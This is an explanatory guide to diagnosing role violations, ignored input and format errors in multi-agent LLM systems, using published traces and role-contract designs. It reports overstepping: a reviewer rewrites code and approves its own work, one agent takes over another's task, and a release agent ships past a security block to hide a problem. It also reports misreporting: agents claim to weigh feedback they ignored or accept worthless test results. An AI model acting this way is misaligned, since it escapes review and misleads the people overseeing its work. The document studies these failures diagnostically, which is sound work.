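# How to recognise, detect and count role violations and ignored input in LLM agents

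## Agents, roles and the three failures

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. An agent is an LLM with a standing prompt, a record of the conversation so far and the ability to act, for example by calling a search engine or running Python code. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Engineers use these systems for tasks such as writing software and solving mathematics problems, and usually give each agent a specialised role.

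In the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that as tasks grow, the skills they need become hard to fit into one agent without conflicts over its prompt, context and objectives. This is the practical reason for splitting the work among agents, but the split makes three failures possible. An agent can do another agent's job (a role violation), carry on as if another agent's work had never arrived (input neglect), or answer in a form that the next step cannot use (a format violation).

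### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a user wants a program that reads a file of household expenses and prints the total for each month. The user also requires the program to use only Python's standard library and fit in one file. Three agents share the work. The planner reads the request and a sample of the data and writes a plan, the coder turns the plan into a program, and the reviewer runs the program and returns a verdict. A short script with no language model in it carries messages between the agents and checks the first line of the reviewer's answer. ACCEPT ends the run, and REVISE sends the program back to the coder.

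Each agent's prompt contains a role specification, which states what the agent is responsible for and what it must leave to other agents. The reviewer's might be: "Check the program against the plan. Begin with ACCEPT or REVISE, then list any defects. Do not change the code."

A handoff happens when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Suppose the planner finds that the dates in the file put the day first, so that 03/04 means 3 April, and writes this into the plan. The coder has not seen the sample, so it relies on the plan for the date format. Without that line, it could write a program that files April's groceries under March.

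The trace is the full record of the run: prompts, messages, tool calls and results. How complete it is affects which failures can be told apart. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, an agent at step $t$ has an observation $x_t$ (such as a new message) and a memory $m_t$. It retrieves a working context $c_t = \phi(x_t, m_t)$, reasons and plans from that context, takes an action $u_t$ and gets a tool result $o_t$. The whole step is then added to memory, $m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t)$ with $h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t)$. The line about dates can be in the coder's memory but not be retrieved by $\phi$, so it is missing from the context when the model writes the code. In the chat log, this looks the same as a coder that had the line in its prompt and did not use it. A trace that includes the exact prompt at every step distinguishes the two cases.

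### The failures in the example

The reviewer runs the program, finds that the totals for March and April are wrong, rewrites the date handling itself and answers ACCEPT. This is a role violation, and it is also overstepping because repairing code is the coder's job. A planner that deletes the sample file after reading it also violates its role, but it isn't overstepping because deleting the file is not another agent's job.

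An example of input neglect occurs one step earlier, when the coder receives the plan, including the line about dates, but writes a program that reads the month first. The label applies only if the input reached the agent and was relevant to what the agent was doing. If the coder reads the line, checks the real file, finds that the month does come first and reports the conflict, it has disagreed with the planner rather than neglected its input.

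The coder might also start with its own analysis of the user's request, draw up its own plan and write the program from that. This form of input neglect is called re-solving from scratch. It is harder to see than a wrong date, because the coder's plan may well resemble the one it was given.

A format violation can be very small. For example, the reviewer answers, "The program looks correct and I found no defects." The verdict is right, but the script searches the first line for the word ACCEPT and does not find it.

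One stretch of a trace can contain all three failures. If the reviewer ignores the coder's program, writes a new one and returns that instead of a verdict, it has overstepped its role, re-solved the task from scratch and broken the required format. Each failure therefore needs its own yes-or-no label, because a labeller who had to pick a single category would leave the other two unrecorded.

### From role flipping to MAST

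Role flipping, a term from early experiments with pairs of chatting agents, was a precursor of role violation. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo work on a task together. One, the "AI user", gave instructions, and the other, the "AI assistant", carried them out. In the running example, a stock trader directs a Python programmer who is building a trading bot. Given the messages so far, $M_t$, the user produces an instruction $I_{t+1} = U(M_t)$ and the assistant produces a solution $S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$. Role flipping happens when the assistant starts to give instructions and the user follows them.

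Li and colleagues tried to prevent role flipping with orders in the prompt ("Never flip roles! Never instruct me!") and a fixed opening for every message. They also ended the chat if the assistant issued an instruction. They reported three more problems: assistants that merely repeated the instruction, "flake" replies that promised action but delivered none, and endless exchanges of thanks and goodbyes. The model is several generations old, so the experiments are poor evidence of how today's agents behave, though the category remains more useful.

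The fixed openings made role flips easier to detect. *CAMEL*'s user agent was supposed to write "Instruction:" and its assistant agent "Solution:", so *Under the Surface* (2024) could search each agent's messages for the other's opening. This works only where the role specification gives each role its own set wording.

None of the four *CAMEL* problems quite covers an agent that stays in its role and ignores what it has received. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, does have a place for it. A team at Berkeley published MAST in 2025 after studying traces from several multi-agent systems. It lists 14 failure modes in three groups, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe as follows:

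- System design issues (modes 1.1 to 1.5) stem from an agent's architecture and the definition of its role.
- Inter-agent misalignment (2.1 to 2.6) arises during the run, from the way agents communicate with one another or with their environment.
- Task verification (3.1 to 3.3) concerns quality control, for instance when an agent stops too early or confirms a success that never happened.

The modes that matter most for the three failures are these, with the MAST definitions in paraphrase.

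| Failure | MAST mode | What the mode covers |
|---|---|---|
| Role violation | 1.2 Disobey role specification | The agent does not keep to the responsibilities and limits of its role, and may end up behaving like another agent |
| Input neglect | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | The agent disregards, or does not adequately consider, input or recommendations from another agent |
| Format violation | 1.1 Disobey task specification (one part of it) | The agent does not keep to the stated constraints or requirements of the task |
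| Re-solving from scratch | No mode of its own: 2.5, 1.3 Step repetition or 2.1 Conversation reset | 1.3: the agent needlessly repeats completed steps. 2.1: the dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose context and progress |

The match is inexact in two places. Mode 1.1 covers much more than format. A coder that uses a forbidden library and a reviewer that leaves out the word ACCEPT have both disobeyed the task specification, but they need entirely different repairs. A count of 1.1 therefore includes failures that aren't format violations. It may also miss some format violations, because 1.1 covers stated requirements, and sometimes the next step depends on a format that nobody wrote down. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides failures differently. Its list of 36 exception types, compiled from 55 studies, has separate entries for role violation and for malformed output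 that downstream systems cannot parse.

Re-solving from scratch is harder to classify. When the coder draws up its own plan, one labeller sees that it ignored the planner and marks 2.5, while another sees planning done twice and marks 1.3. If the coder also responds to the task as though it had just arrived, a third might choose 2.1. All three choices are defensible, but they split one behaviour across two of MAST's three groups. Anyone who wants to know how often agents start over has to define that behaviour separately and give it its own label. Adding up the counts for the three modes would not give the answer, because each mode also includes other behaviours.

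The groups also suggest causes. Role violation is listed under system design, which implies that a better role specification would fix it. Sometimes it would, but an agent can also break a clear rule, and you can't tell from the label alone which happened.

### Four systems that recur in the evidence

The MAST team labelled traces from seven frameworks, and four of them come up again and again in work on these failures.

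ChatDev imitates a small software company. In the version that Qian, Liu and colleagues describe (*ChatDev*, 2023), the work runs through design, coding and testing. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and another responds until they agree on a solution.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) also imitates a software company, but organises it as an assembly line. It defines five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer) and specifies each by a name, profile, goal and constraints. The agents exchange structured documents instead of chatting.

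*HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) works on existing code. Its Planner directs a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs and tests it. The Planner's messages to these three agents have a Context field for the background and a Request field for what to do.

AG2 MathChat solves mathematics problems by conversation. AG2 is an open-source framework for building agents that talk to one another. The original design, in *MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), pairs one LLM agent with a "user proxy" that runs the agent's code and sends back the results. Later versions use three agents. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier in sequence.

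The systems differ in what a handoff delivers, and that determines what can count as neglect. ChatDev passes only the agreed solutions from one phase to the next, so a programmer cannot neglect a remark from the design phase that never made it into the solution. MetaGPT's agents publish documents to a shared pool, and each agent follows the kinds that suit its role, so a document in the pool may never have reached a given agent. In HyperAgent, a small language model condenses the other agents' logs before the Planner gets them, and the condensed version can omit details. Judging neglect in any of these systems requires checking the receiving agent's actual input.

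Systems differ just as much in what a role allows. Li and colleagues warned that an assistant's questions can contribute to role flipping. Qian and colleagues, who borrowed their prompting method, built a deliberate "role reversal" into ChatDev. Before answering, the assistant asks its instructor for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library. The same question to the same kind of partner can therefore be a warning sign in one system and correct behaviour in the other, and we can tell which only by checking the role specification.

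A role description doesn't always settle whether an agent has ignored its input. The Code Executor in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* receives the original problem and the Problem Solver's draft, and its job is to "compute/verify the solution using Python code". An executor that solves the problem afresh and never refers to the draft has arguably done the "compute" part of its job. Whether it has also neglected its input depends on whether the slash means "and" or "or".

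### Why a final score hides these failures

Most agent benchmarks record whether the final result was right. Cemri and colleagues object that such a score shows that an agent failed but not how, so developers change the prompt by guesswork, which may fix one problem and cause another.

A run can also be scored as a success despite a fault in the process, or as a failure despite a correct program. In the example, the reviewer that repaired the date handling itself produced a program that passes every test, so the run counts as a success, although no second agent checked the final code. The coder that planned everything again may also produce a correct program, but the planner's work is then done twice. The reviewer that left out ACCEPT can turn a finished, correct program into a failed run if the script keeps waiting until it reaches its limit.

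MathChat shows how this last case can arise in a real system. The conversation ends only when the agent puts its final answer inside a typesetting command for a box, or when the rounds run out. Wu and colleagues extracted only boxed answers when counting correct ones. A right answer outside the box would therefore look the same as a wrong answer in the accuracy figure, though fixing it requires a change to the output format rather than better mathematics.

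Longer runs make it even harder to tell which agent caused a failure. Qi and colleagues describe how a local error can spread over successive rounds until its effects hide where it began. If the coder misreads the dates and the reviewer then spends six rounds on the resulting errors, the reviewer seems responsible for the final failure.

A failure that leaves the result intact is probably not worth counting in a throwaway script. Cemri and colleagues separate fatal failure modes from benign ones, in which messy behaviour can still end in success. The case for counting such failures is much stronger where somebody added a reviewer because the coder makes mistakes. A reviewer that rewrites code and approves its own work has removed that safeguard, and the score will not show the loss until the reviewer gets something wrong.

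## What the failures look like in a transcript

A final score can hide all three failures, so finding them requires reading traces. HyperAgent's logs are useful for this because they separate each agent's working notes from the messages it sends. The Navigator's own notes are on one kind of line, and what the Planner receives is on lines headed "Navigator->Planner". Several of the failures below are visible only when you compare the two.

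### Agents that leave their role

In one run from the MAST collection, HyperAgent had to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The Navigator's job was to find the relevant code. It also wrote "a possible solution" in its notes, with an example of the modified code, but its message to the Planner contained only the existing code of two classes. Cemri and colleagues labelled the proposed fix a role violation (mode 1.2), because nobody had asked the Navigator for one. They labelled its omission from the message information withholding (mode 2.4).

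The two labels are hard to reconcile. The Navigator was right to leave the draft out of its message if drafting fixes is outside its role, but if the Planner needed the draft, it seems odd to fault the Navigator for writing it. The role violation is also mild, since the published lines show no change to any file. Anyone counting role violations should decide beforehand whether to include private notes or only messages and actions, because the Navigator's draft would not count under the second rule.

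The second run concerns another matplotlib bug, in three-dimensional plots. The agents failed to reproduce it and began looking for something else to edit. The Planner told the Editor to write the user a reply recommending a newer version of matplotlib, offering a workaround and suggesting a different kind of plot. The Planner then decided to "Wait for the user's response".

The task came from SWE-Bench Lite, a benchmark in which the system has to repair the code itself, so no user was there to respond. The instruction to the Editor shows the failure, because from there on the Planner provides user support instead of directing a repair. This isn't overstepping, as no other agent in HyperAgent has the job of user support.

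The same log contains the Planner's opening paragraph twice, word for word. Cemri and colleagues also marked step repetition and conversation reset. Exact repeats need to be checked against the timestamps or step numbers, because a logger can print one line twice.

One failure in ChatDev is harder to classify. Its chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the user's constraints. To spot this in a transcript, a reader can find the marker that closes the discussion and check who sent it and what was still unresolved. Cemri and colleagues count this as a role violation, but the breach of role is inferred from what chief executives usually do. ChatDev lets either agent in a pair send the marker, and the chief executive's original prompt doesn't give it the sole right to do so. The rule that only a superior may close a discussion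 was added later, as part of the repair. The trace does show that the discussion ended too early, which MAST lists separately as premature termination (3.1).

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which an agent kept to its role. An engineer agent needed a governance agent's approval for a data release. It declined to create the approval file itself, telling the governance agent that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine".

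### Agents that disregard what they receive

The clearest published case of input neglect involves a school arithmetic problem. A painter has 12 rooms to paint, each takes 7 hours, and 5 are finished. How much longer will the job take? The first agent worked out 49 hours for the 7 remaining rooms, then counted the finished rooms twice by subtracting the 35 hours already worked, and answered 14.

The agent next received a request to check another agent's solution, 84 − 35 = 49. It confirmed the 84 and the 35 but said there was a calculation error, then gave the same equation as its correction. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. In its last message, it claimed to take account of "the correct solutions and feedback provided by the other agents" and answered 14.

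You need both the feedback and the final answer to show neglect. The agent accepts that the remaining time is 49 hours, then answers 14 without mentioning the difference. If it had argued that 49 was wrong, even badly, this would have been a disagreement.

A less obvious case occurs in the first matplotlib run. The Executor wrote that its test output was "just an example". The Planner replied, "Thank you for running the test and providing the results", and treated the test as passed. Cemri and colleagues did not mark this as ignored input (2.5), but the label fits, because the Planner accepted the output and ignored the sentence showing that it was worthless as evidence.

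*CooperBench* (2026) reports cases in which an agent redoes work its partner has already done. In this benchmark, two coding agents each add one feature to the same software. They work on separate copies of the code and can exchange messages, but neither can see the other's edits. The benchmark then merges the copies and runs the tests.

In one run, agent A was adding a pattern that recognises GUIDs, a standard kind of identifier. A told agent B that the pattern included the surrounding curly braces, and warned that the merge would conflict if B added the same type. B answered that it would add the complete section, including "your guid type". The merged program kept B's version, which lacked the braces, and the GUID tests failed.

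B's one decision fits three labels. B overstepped, since the words "your guid type" show it knew the work was A's. It neglected A's input, since it left out the braces A had described. It also re-solved A's task by writing the whole pattern from scratch. B may have copied A's part to keep the two versions identical and avoid the conflict, but that would have required A's exact text.

In another run, A reported that it had renamed a function from `edit_file` to `edit_files` and that it now handled several files at once. B replied that it would continue from "the current state I see", which still had the old function. After the merge, B's code received a list of files where it expected a single name, and the command failed. B at least had a reason for relying on its own copy, but whether that reason was good enough is a separate question from whether B used A's message.

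*CooperBench* sorts 50 failed runs by cause, based on a manual reading of each. In 42% of them (21 runs), one agent had clearly communicated what it was doing and the other carried on as though that work did not exist. The runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it shows that neglect is a common reason for failing at this kind of task, but not how often agents neglect each other in general.

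In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question and revise their answers over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors in 3,211 failed debates. After agents had agreed too early, they went on to ignore a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate for comparable rounds. The turns just after the first agreement are therefore a sensible place to start looking for ignored corrections in a debate transcript.

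### When a fact goes missing

The household-expenses program may read the month first because another agent withheld the date format, because the coder ignored it, or because it was lost from the context. Cemri and colleagues warn that these failures can produce the same visible behaviour. A reader can tell them apart by checking whether the date format appears in the sender's own notes or files, in the message it sent, and in the exact prompt the receiver had when it acted.

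| Sender's notes or files | Message sent | Receiver's prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Absent | The sender withheld the fact |
| Present | Present | Never present | Delivery failed |
| Present | Present | Present earlier, absent at this turn | The system cut off or failed to retrieve the context |
| Present | Present | Present at this turn | The receiver ignored the fact, or considered and rejected it |
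| Present, but nobody contacted this agent | No message | Absent | The receiver never asked |

HyperAgent's work on pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows why the first row matters. The Navigator's notes end with the cause of the bug and code to fix it. Its message to the Planner names the right file and function but leaves out the cause and the fix. The Planner thanks it and proposes to investigate how to change the error handling. Anyone who reads only the messages won't see that the Navigator had already solved the problem.

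Cemri and colleagues labelled this run a mismatch between reasoning and action (2.6). The Navigator also withheld a fix in the first matplotlib run, but they labelled that one withholding (2.4). Both labels are reasonable, but counting only 2.4 will miss some withheld solutions.

*EDGE* (2026), a method for finding several errors in one trace, has a template for withholding with two entries: the information that one agent did not pass on, and the reason the other agent needed it. If you can't fill in the second, the sender may have left out something irrelevant. An agent can also withhold a plan. In *AgentsNet* (2025), some agents chose a strategy in their first private reasoning and followed it to the end without telling their neighbours. A neighbour that works against such a strategy has not ignored input, because it was never told about the strategy.

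A message can fail to reach an agent in time even when the log looks complete. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report about PraisonAI, an agent framework. The framework added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent had no task to work on. A history saved at the end of such a run could still contain the message, so the agent would appear to have ignored it. The fault is in the framework's code, so rewriting the agent's prompt would not fix it.

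Lost context is hard to prove from an agent's behaviour. In a HyperAgent run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the Executor found that its test needed a package called lightgbm, which wasn't installed. It rewrote the test to use a different model, but later told the Planner that lightgbm was still missing and had to be installed, as if it had never rewritten the test. Cemri and colleagues labelled this as loss of conversation history (1.4). Yet in the same message the Executor correctly recalls that it had reinstalled scikit-learn in the meantime, so at least part of the recent history was still available. The rewrite may have been missing from the Executor's context, or the Executor may have ignored it. Only the prompt that produced the message would show which happened. The painter case doesn't have this ambiguity, because the other agent's solution is in the prompt.

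Sometimes the receiving agent uses the information it is given, but the information is false. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes two agents planning a route across a seven-by-seven street map where only agent 2 could see the walls. Agent 2 swapped rows and columns, so a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). Agent 1 corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list of walls, and the false ones affected the agreed route. Agent 1 did not ignore its input, though you could fault it for not checking. Telling it to pay more attention to its partner would make this failure worse.

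### The agent that never asked

The last row of the table is common when agents work for different people. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs of such systems across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security and commerce. Each agent acted for its own principal, the person or organisation it represented, and had documents and tools that the others could not see. A directory listed the other agents. From the traces the team derived 20 failure modes in four groups:

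- Discovery and delegation covers finding the right agent and giving it the right work.
- Grounding and consistency covers wrong beliefs about what others hold, and records that disagree.
- Verification covers claims that an agent accepts without checking, and contradictions it finds but does not act on.
- Conduct and fidelity covers acts against the agent's principal or against the rules of the exchange.

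The first mode on the list is the "silent lead", a leading agent that never contacts an agent in the directory whose material it needs. In one run, the lead had to draft a fee letter for a loan. It had two documents and wrote that a third, the commitment letter, was "not available for review". The communications analyst had that letter and was in the directory, but the lead contacted none of its three colleagues. In another run, the lead looked at the directory and decided that the other agents had "no role in this deliverable".

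This differs from input neglect because no input ever arrived. The nearest MAST mode is 2.2, failing to ask for clarification. To confirm that the lead never asked, you have to search the whole run for a message to the agent that held the document, and check that the directory listed that agent. You also have to read the task, because some silence is due to its wording. Whether a lead made contact depended largely on whether the task named the documents that the other agents held.

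In a contrasting run from the same study, a coordinator asked a legal specialist whether a customer discount had been approved. The specialist sent the approval record, which limited price protection to 12 months and capped renewal increases at 7%. The coordinator never passed this on to the agent that kept the customer database, and the final entry failed several checks. The coordinator had received the input, and Shekkizhar and colleagues match the failure to MAST's ignored input. From the database agent's side, the same event looks like withholding, so the ignored-input label belongs on the coordinator's turn.

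What counts as a fault also changes when agents act for different principals. A seller's agent should keep its lowest acceptable price private, and in one negotiation such an agent broke its instructions by revealing it. An agent can also disregard a warning because its private instructions require it to. In one software release, a security agent filed a block, but the release agent shipped anyway because it had a private instruction to cover up the problem. In the message log this looks like neglect, and the reason appears only in the release agent's own instructions.

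Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic tagging, with people checking the consequential labels, and they claim to show which failures occur rather than how often. Their list also has no equivalent of MAST's step repetition or conversation reset, so it is poorly suited to counting agents that start over.

### Derailment, unsuitable roles and unread images

Task derailment (2.3) is easy to confuse with role violation because both involve an agent doing something it shouldn't. It helps to ask whether the same action would be right if a different agent took it. The reviewer oversteps its role when it rewrites the date handling, because the work itself is fine but belongs to the coder. If a mathematics agent works out what a man spent at a market and then answers with the money he had left, that is derailment, because the answer would be wrong from any agent. The two can also occur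 together. The HyperAgent Planner that waited for a user had left its role and had also switched its goal from repairing code to giving advice.

An agent can also keep to a role that was wrong for the task, in which case the fix belongs in the step that assigns roles. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, ran an LLM auditor alongside 14,400 cases in six medical multi-agent systems. One system recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist, to interpret a microscope slide of cervical tissue. Such mismatches affected 22.71% of the audited assignments in systems that choose roles for each case.

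More often (42.73% of cases), a specialist agent gave a reply that any generalist could have written. For example, an internist agent described a specimen as "reddish" and "moist" but did not assess bleeding or blood supply. I would count this as poor work within the role, not a role violation, unless the role specification requires specific findings.

The audit also covers a failure related to input neglect, in which an agent answers without using the image that the question requires. One question showed a tissue image with a boxed structure and arrows, and asked whether the structure was the fibrous material that the dye Congo red stains. The agent replied with general facts about amyloid fibrils and mentioned nothing in the picture. Zhu and colleagues found this behaviour in 4.59% of cases, and in 16.26% of those from PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. It falls outside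 this report's definition of input neglect because the image came with the question and not from another agent, but in both failures the input is in the prompt and the reply contains no trace of it. An agent that did use the image can still give a generic reply, so proof requires running the case again without the image.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. When medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's decisions across all ten of its failure types, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 missed failures among the 200 cases it had passed. The auditor did better than its average on unused images and mismatched roles.

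### Classifying a suspicious turn

A single line is rarely enough to classify a failure. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, list what a judgement about one step depends on: the step itself, the actions before and after it, the limits of the task and the role of the agent. Software can suggest where to look, but it is better at naming the agent than the step. On their test of finding the root fault, their trained model named the right agent in 81% of cases and the right step in 63%. Gemini 3.1 Flash managed 62% and 23%. Treat a flagged step as a place to start reading, and then work through the following:

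1. Gather the role specification, the task, the agent's exact prompt at this turn, and the messages and tool results on either side of it.
2. Find a line in the role specification that the turn contradicts. If you find one, mark a role violation, and add overstepping if the work belongs to another agent. If the specification doesn't cover the point, record a gap in the specification instead.
3. Check whether the turn still serves the task. If it pursues a different goal and would be wrong from any agent, mark derailment, with or without a role violation.
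4. Look for relevant work by other agents that the turn fails to reflect. If that work is missing from the prompt, use the table above to find where it stopped, and do not mark neglect.
5. If the work is in the prompt, look for a place where the agent uses it or gives a reason for setting it aside. A phrase such as "considering the feedback" is not a use. If you find neither, mark input neglect, and add re-solving from scratch if the agent did the whole job again.
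6. Check whether the next step can use the answer in the form it has. If it can't, mark a format violation.
7. Beside each label, copy the line that supports it. The annotators of *CooperBench* followed a similar rule: without evidence from the conversation, they recorded an ordinary coding fault and not a failure of coordination. If the trace lacks the prompt or the notes you need, write "undetermined".

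## Writing roles and handoffs so that a breach can be tested

Many role prompts list only skills and broad duties. Almost any action would fit these, so no turn could clearly contradict the prompt.

A testable specification covers the acts the role requires, the acts it forbids, the kinds of message the agent may send, the inputs it must use and the form of its output. The writer of each rule should be able to name what in a trace would show a breach. Otherwise, labellers will have to decide for themselves what counts as one, and they will probably disagree.

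### ChatDev's prompts before and after

Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts to keep agents to their roles. These are the main changes for two of them.

| Role | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | Can help programmers to assess code, "fix bugs" and offer proposals | Identifies bugs, optimises performance, enforces coding standards and suggests improvements |
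| Chief executive | Is an "active decision-maker", and also "leader, manager, and executor" | Has authority to "make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate" |

Under the original prompt, a reviewer that rewrites the program is using one of its listed abilities, so a labeller has no grounds for calling this overstepping. The revision improves the prompt by dropping the words about fixing bugs, but it doesn't forbid editing, and "optimizing performance" could still cover replacing a slow loop. It also doesn't specify which documents the reviewer must read or whether the reviewer has to give a verdict.

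The revised prompt for the test engineer includes the order "Do not miss any cases". A labeller can't tell whether the agent obeyed, because nobody has the complete list of cases.

The chief executive's new authority was meant to stop the chief product officer from closing discussions too early. But none of the five revised role prompts that Cemri and colleagues print forbids agents other than the chief executive from closing a discussion. The product officer's prompt isn't among the five. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), which reprints ChatDev's prompts, shows a product officer "responsible for all product-related matters". An agent with that prompt could reasonably close a discussion about the product.

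The missing ban may be somewhere else in the system. Qian and colleagues note that ChatDev's system prompts also cover communication protocols and termination conditions, so a labeller should collect all the instructions an agent received, along with any limits in the code. If the ban isn't there either, it needs to be written. It could read, "Only the chief executive may send the closing marker, and only after the discussion records a decision on every constraint in the user's request." A labeller can check who sent the marker and compare the decisions with the request, which a rule that only says "when appropriate" doesn't allow.

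### Required, forbidden and permitted acts

The chief executive's prompt shows why a permission for one agent is not a prohibition for the others. Older research on multi-agent systems separated obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies this distinction to LLM agents.

*ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) defines a role contract for agent $i$ as a pair of sets, $C_i = (\mathcal{O}_i, \mathcal{B}_i)$, where $\mathcal{O}_i$ contains the required behaviours and $\mathcal{B}_i$ the prohibited ones. A separate list, $b_i \in \{0,1\}^m$, covers $m$ kinds of message, such as asserting, verifying, delegating or summarising, with a 1 for each kind the role may send and a 0 for each it may not. A controller scores every message against these rules before other agents see it.

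The list of message kinds catches breaches that a list of topics would miss. In one example, a memory-writer, whose job is to record the state of the task, wrote that the user should choose option B because it was cheaper. The corrected message recorded that option B had the lowest cost. Both messages contain the same fact about price, but the first breaches the role because it makes a recommendation.

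Each required behaviour needs a condition that says when it applies. Maliha and colleagues add a violation for every required behaviour missing from a message. If $\mathcal{O}_i$ includes "give a verdict" without a condition, a reviewer that stops to report a missing file has broken its contract. Changing the wording to "give a verdict once you have the plan and the program" avoids this.

Forbidden acts are easiest to test when the rule refers to something visible. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, ran a planner, a solver and a reviewer in sequence. The planner's system prompt calls for "only general instructions", which is vague, but its task prompt also forbids it to "perform any calculations, or produce answers or intermediate numerical solutions". A labeller can look for a number in the plan that is neither in the problem nor a step number, and check where it came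 from.

The counts suggest that the planner mostly obeyed the instruction not to give answers. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 66.5% of messages on mathematics problems and 66.6% on general questions contained an answer, close to the two-thirds you'd expect if two of the three agents always answer and the planner never does. When the same model ran as three agents without separate roles, the shares were 99.7% and 100%.

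A total can hide exceptions, though. With the sister model Qwen2.5-Instruct, the share in mathematics was 69.8%. If each agent sent a third of the messages, the solver and reviewer can account for at most 66.7%, so the annotating model must have labelled something as an answer in at least 9% of the planner's messages. Some of these labels may be wrong, because the annotator was 92% accurate against human labels. Counting the planner's breaches properly would require separate figures for each agent.

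A longer list of prohibitions isn't always better. Maliha and colleagues warn that their controller may "over-correct" useful behaviour that roles legitimately share if the contract is underspecified. When they prevented an agent's corrected behaviour from overlapping at all with other roles, success on an office-workflow benchmark was 69.8%, compared with 76.4% under a milder penalty. Their restriction applied to numerical representations of messages, not written rules, but a written ban on "reasoning about the plan" would probably block useful behaviour in a reviewer too.

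### Inputs that leave a mark on the output

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reduces a contract to a role name, the required inputs and the required outputs, such as a review log from a reviewer. This is a good start for a handoff, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does between receiving the inputs and producing the outputs. A reviewer could rewrite the program it receives and still meet the contract by producing a good log.

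*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026), which generates a team of agents from a task description, adds rules about behaviour. Each agent gets a list of input and output fields, "behavioral assertions" that its work must satisfy and "forbidden patterns" that must not occur. A checker passes an output $y_i$ to the next agent only if $y_i \in \mathcal{C}_i$, the set of outputs that meet these criteria.

In one generated team, an analyst lists the special cases that a Python function must handle, such as an empty list. A strategy planner must then say how to handle each of these cases, and a code verifier must answer FAIL if the program lacks a guard for a case that the function's description explicitly mentions. This is easier to check than "Do not miss any cases" because the analyst's list is finite. An agent that ignores the list will leave cases out, and comparing its output with the list will show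 which ones.

The list also helps to identify which agent made an error. Suppose the function should test for "less than" but the code tests for "less than or equal to". If the analyst never flagged the strict inequality, Xu and Tai treat the error as the analyst's and run the analyst again. If the analyst flagged it and the coder ignored it, Xu and Tai send the task back to the coder, and only this second case is input neglect.

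One of their runs shows a problem with such a rule. The coder had to write a program in which every planned special case was "traceable to a guard clause or branch", and the plan called for early returns. The verifier passed a program without separate guards for an empty list and a single element, because the loop already returned the right result for both. On a strict reading of the rule, the coder broke its contract even though its code was correct. A better rule would require the program to return the listed result for each listed case, which a test can check.

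Sometimes the required input never arrives. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles this by separating assumptions from guarantees. In its example, the environment must supply valid authorisation information (the assumption), and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit (the guarantee). Agent $M$ satisfies the contract if

$$[\![M]\!] \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

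where $[\![M]\!]$ is the set of things the agent can do, $G$ the behaviours that keep the guarantee and $\overline{A}$ those in which the assumption fails. So an agent that never received the plan can't breach a duty to use it. But the formula also excuses whatever else the agent does in that situation, including approving the program unseen. A contract therefore needs a separate rule for missing input.

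Checking the prompt against the contract before any run can also help. Xu and Tai's system generated a classifier that had to sort mathematics problems by subject without solving them. An automatic check rejected it three times, in the first and third rounds because its prompt contained instructions to solve the problem. If such an agent gives answers, the fault is in its prompt, and a new model won't fix it.

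### May an agent redo earlier work?

For mathematics problems, Cemri and colleagues wrote prompts for a Problem Solver, a Coder and a Verifier. The Problem Solver must write a solution "independent of the solutions provided by other agents", and the Coder's prompt has a similar instruction for its program. A Coder that solves the whole problem again from scratch is therefore following its prompt, and labelling its turn as step repetition or ignored input would be a mistake.

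Xu and Tai gave the solution verifier in their mathematics team nearly the opposite rule. The verifier "Must not produce its own full solution", so a complete new solution is a breach. It should go through the existing steps and substitute the answer back into the problem.

Solving the problem a second time can expose an error that a reader of the first solution would accept, but it takes as much work as the first and may leave two answers with nobody responsible for choosing between them. Checking the existing steps takes less work and keeps the solver responsible for the solution, but it can miss a mistake in how the solver set up the problem, because every later step may follow correctly from that mistake.

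Xu and Tai's rule also conflicts with another in the same contract, which requires the verifier to return FAIL "with corrected verified_answer" if the answer fails the substitution test. For a hard problem, the verifier may be unable to find the right answer without solving the problem. Their instructions for the team also cover a FAIL without an answer, which the team reports as a failure. Making that the normal outcome would remove the conflict.

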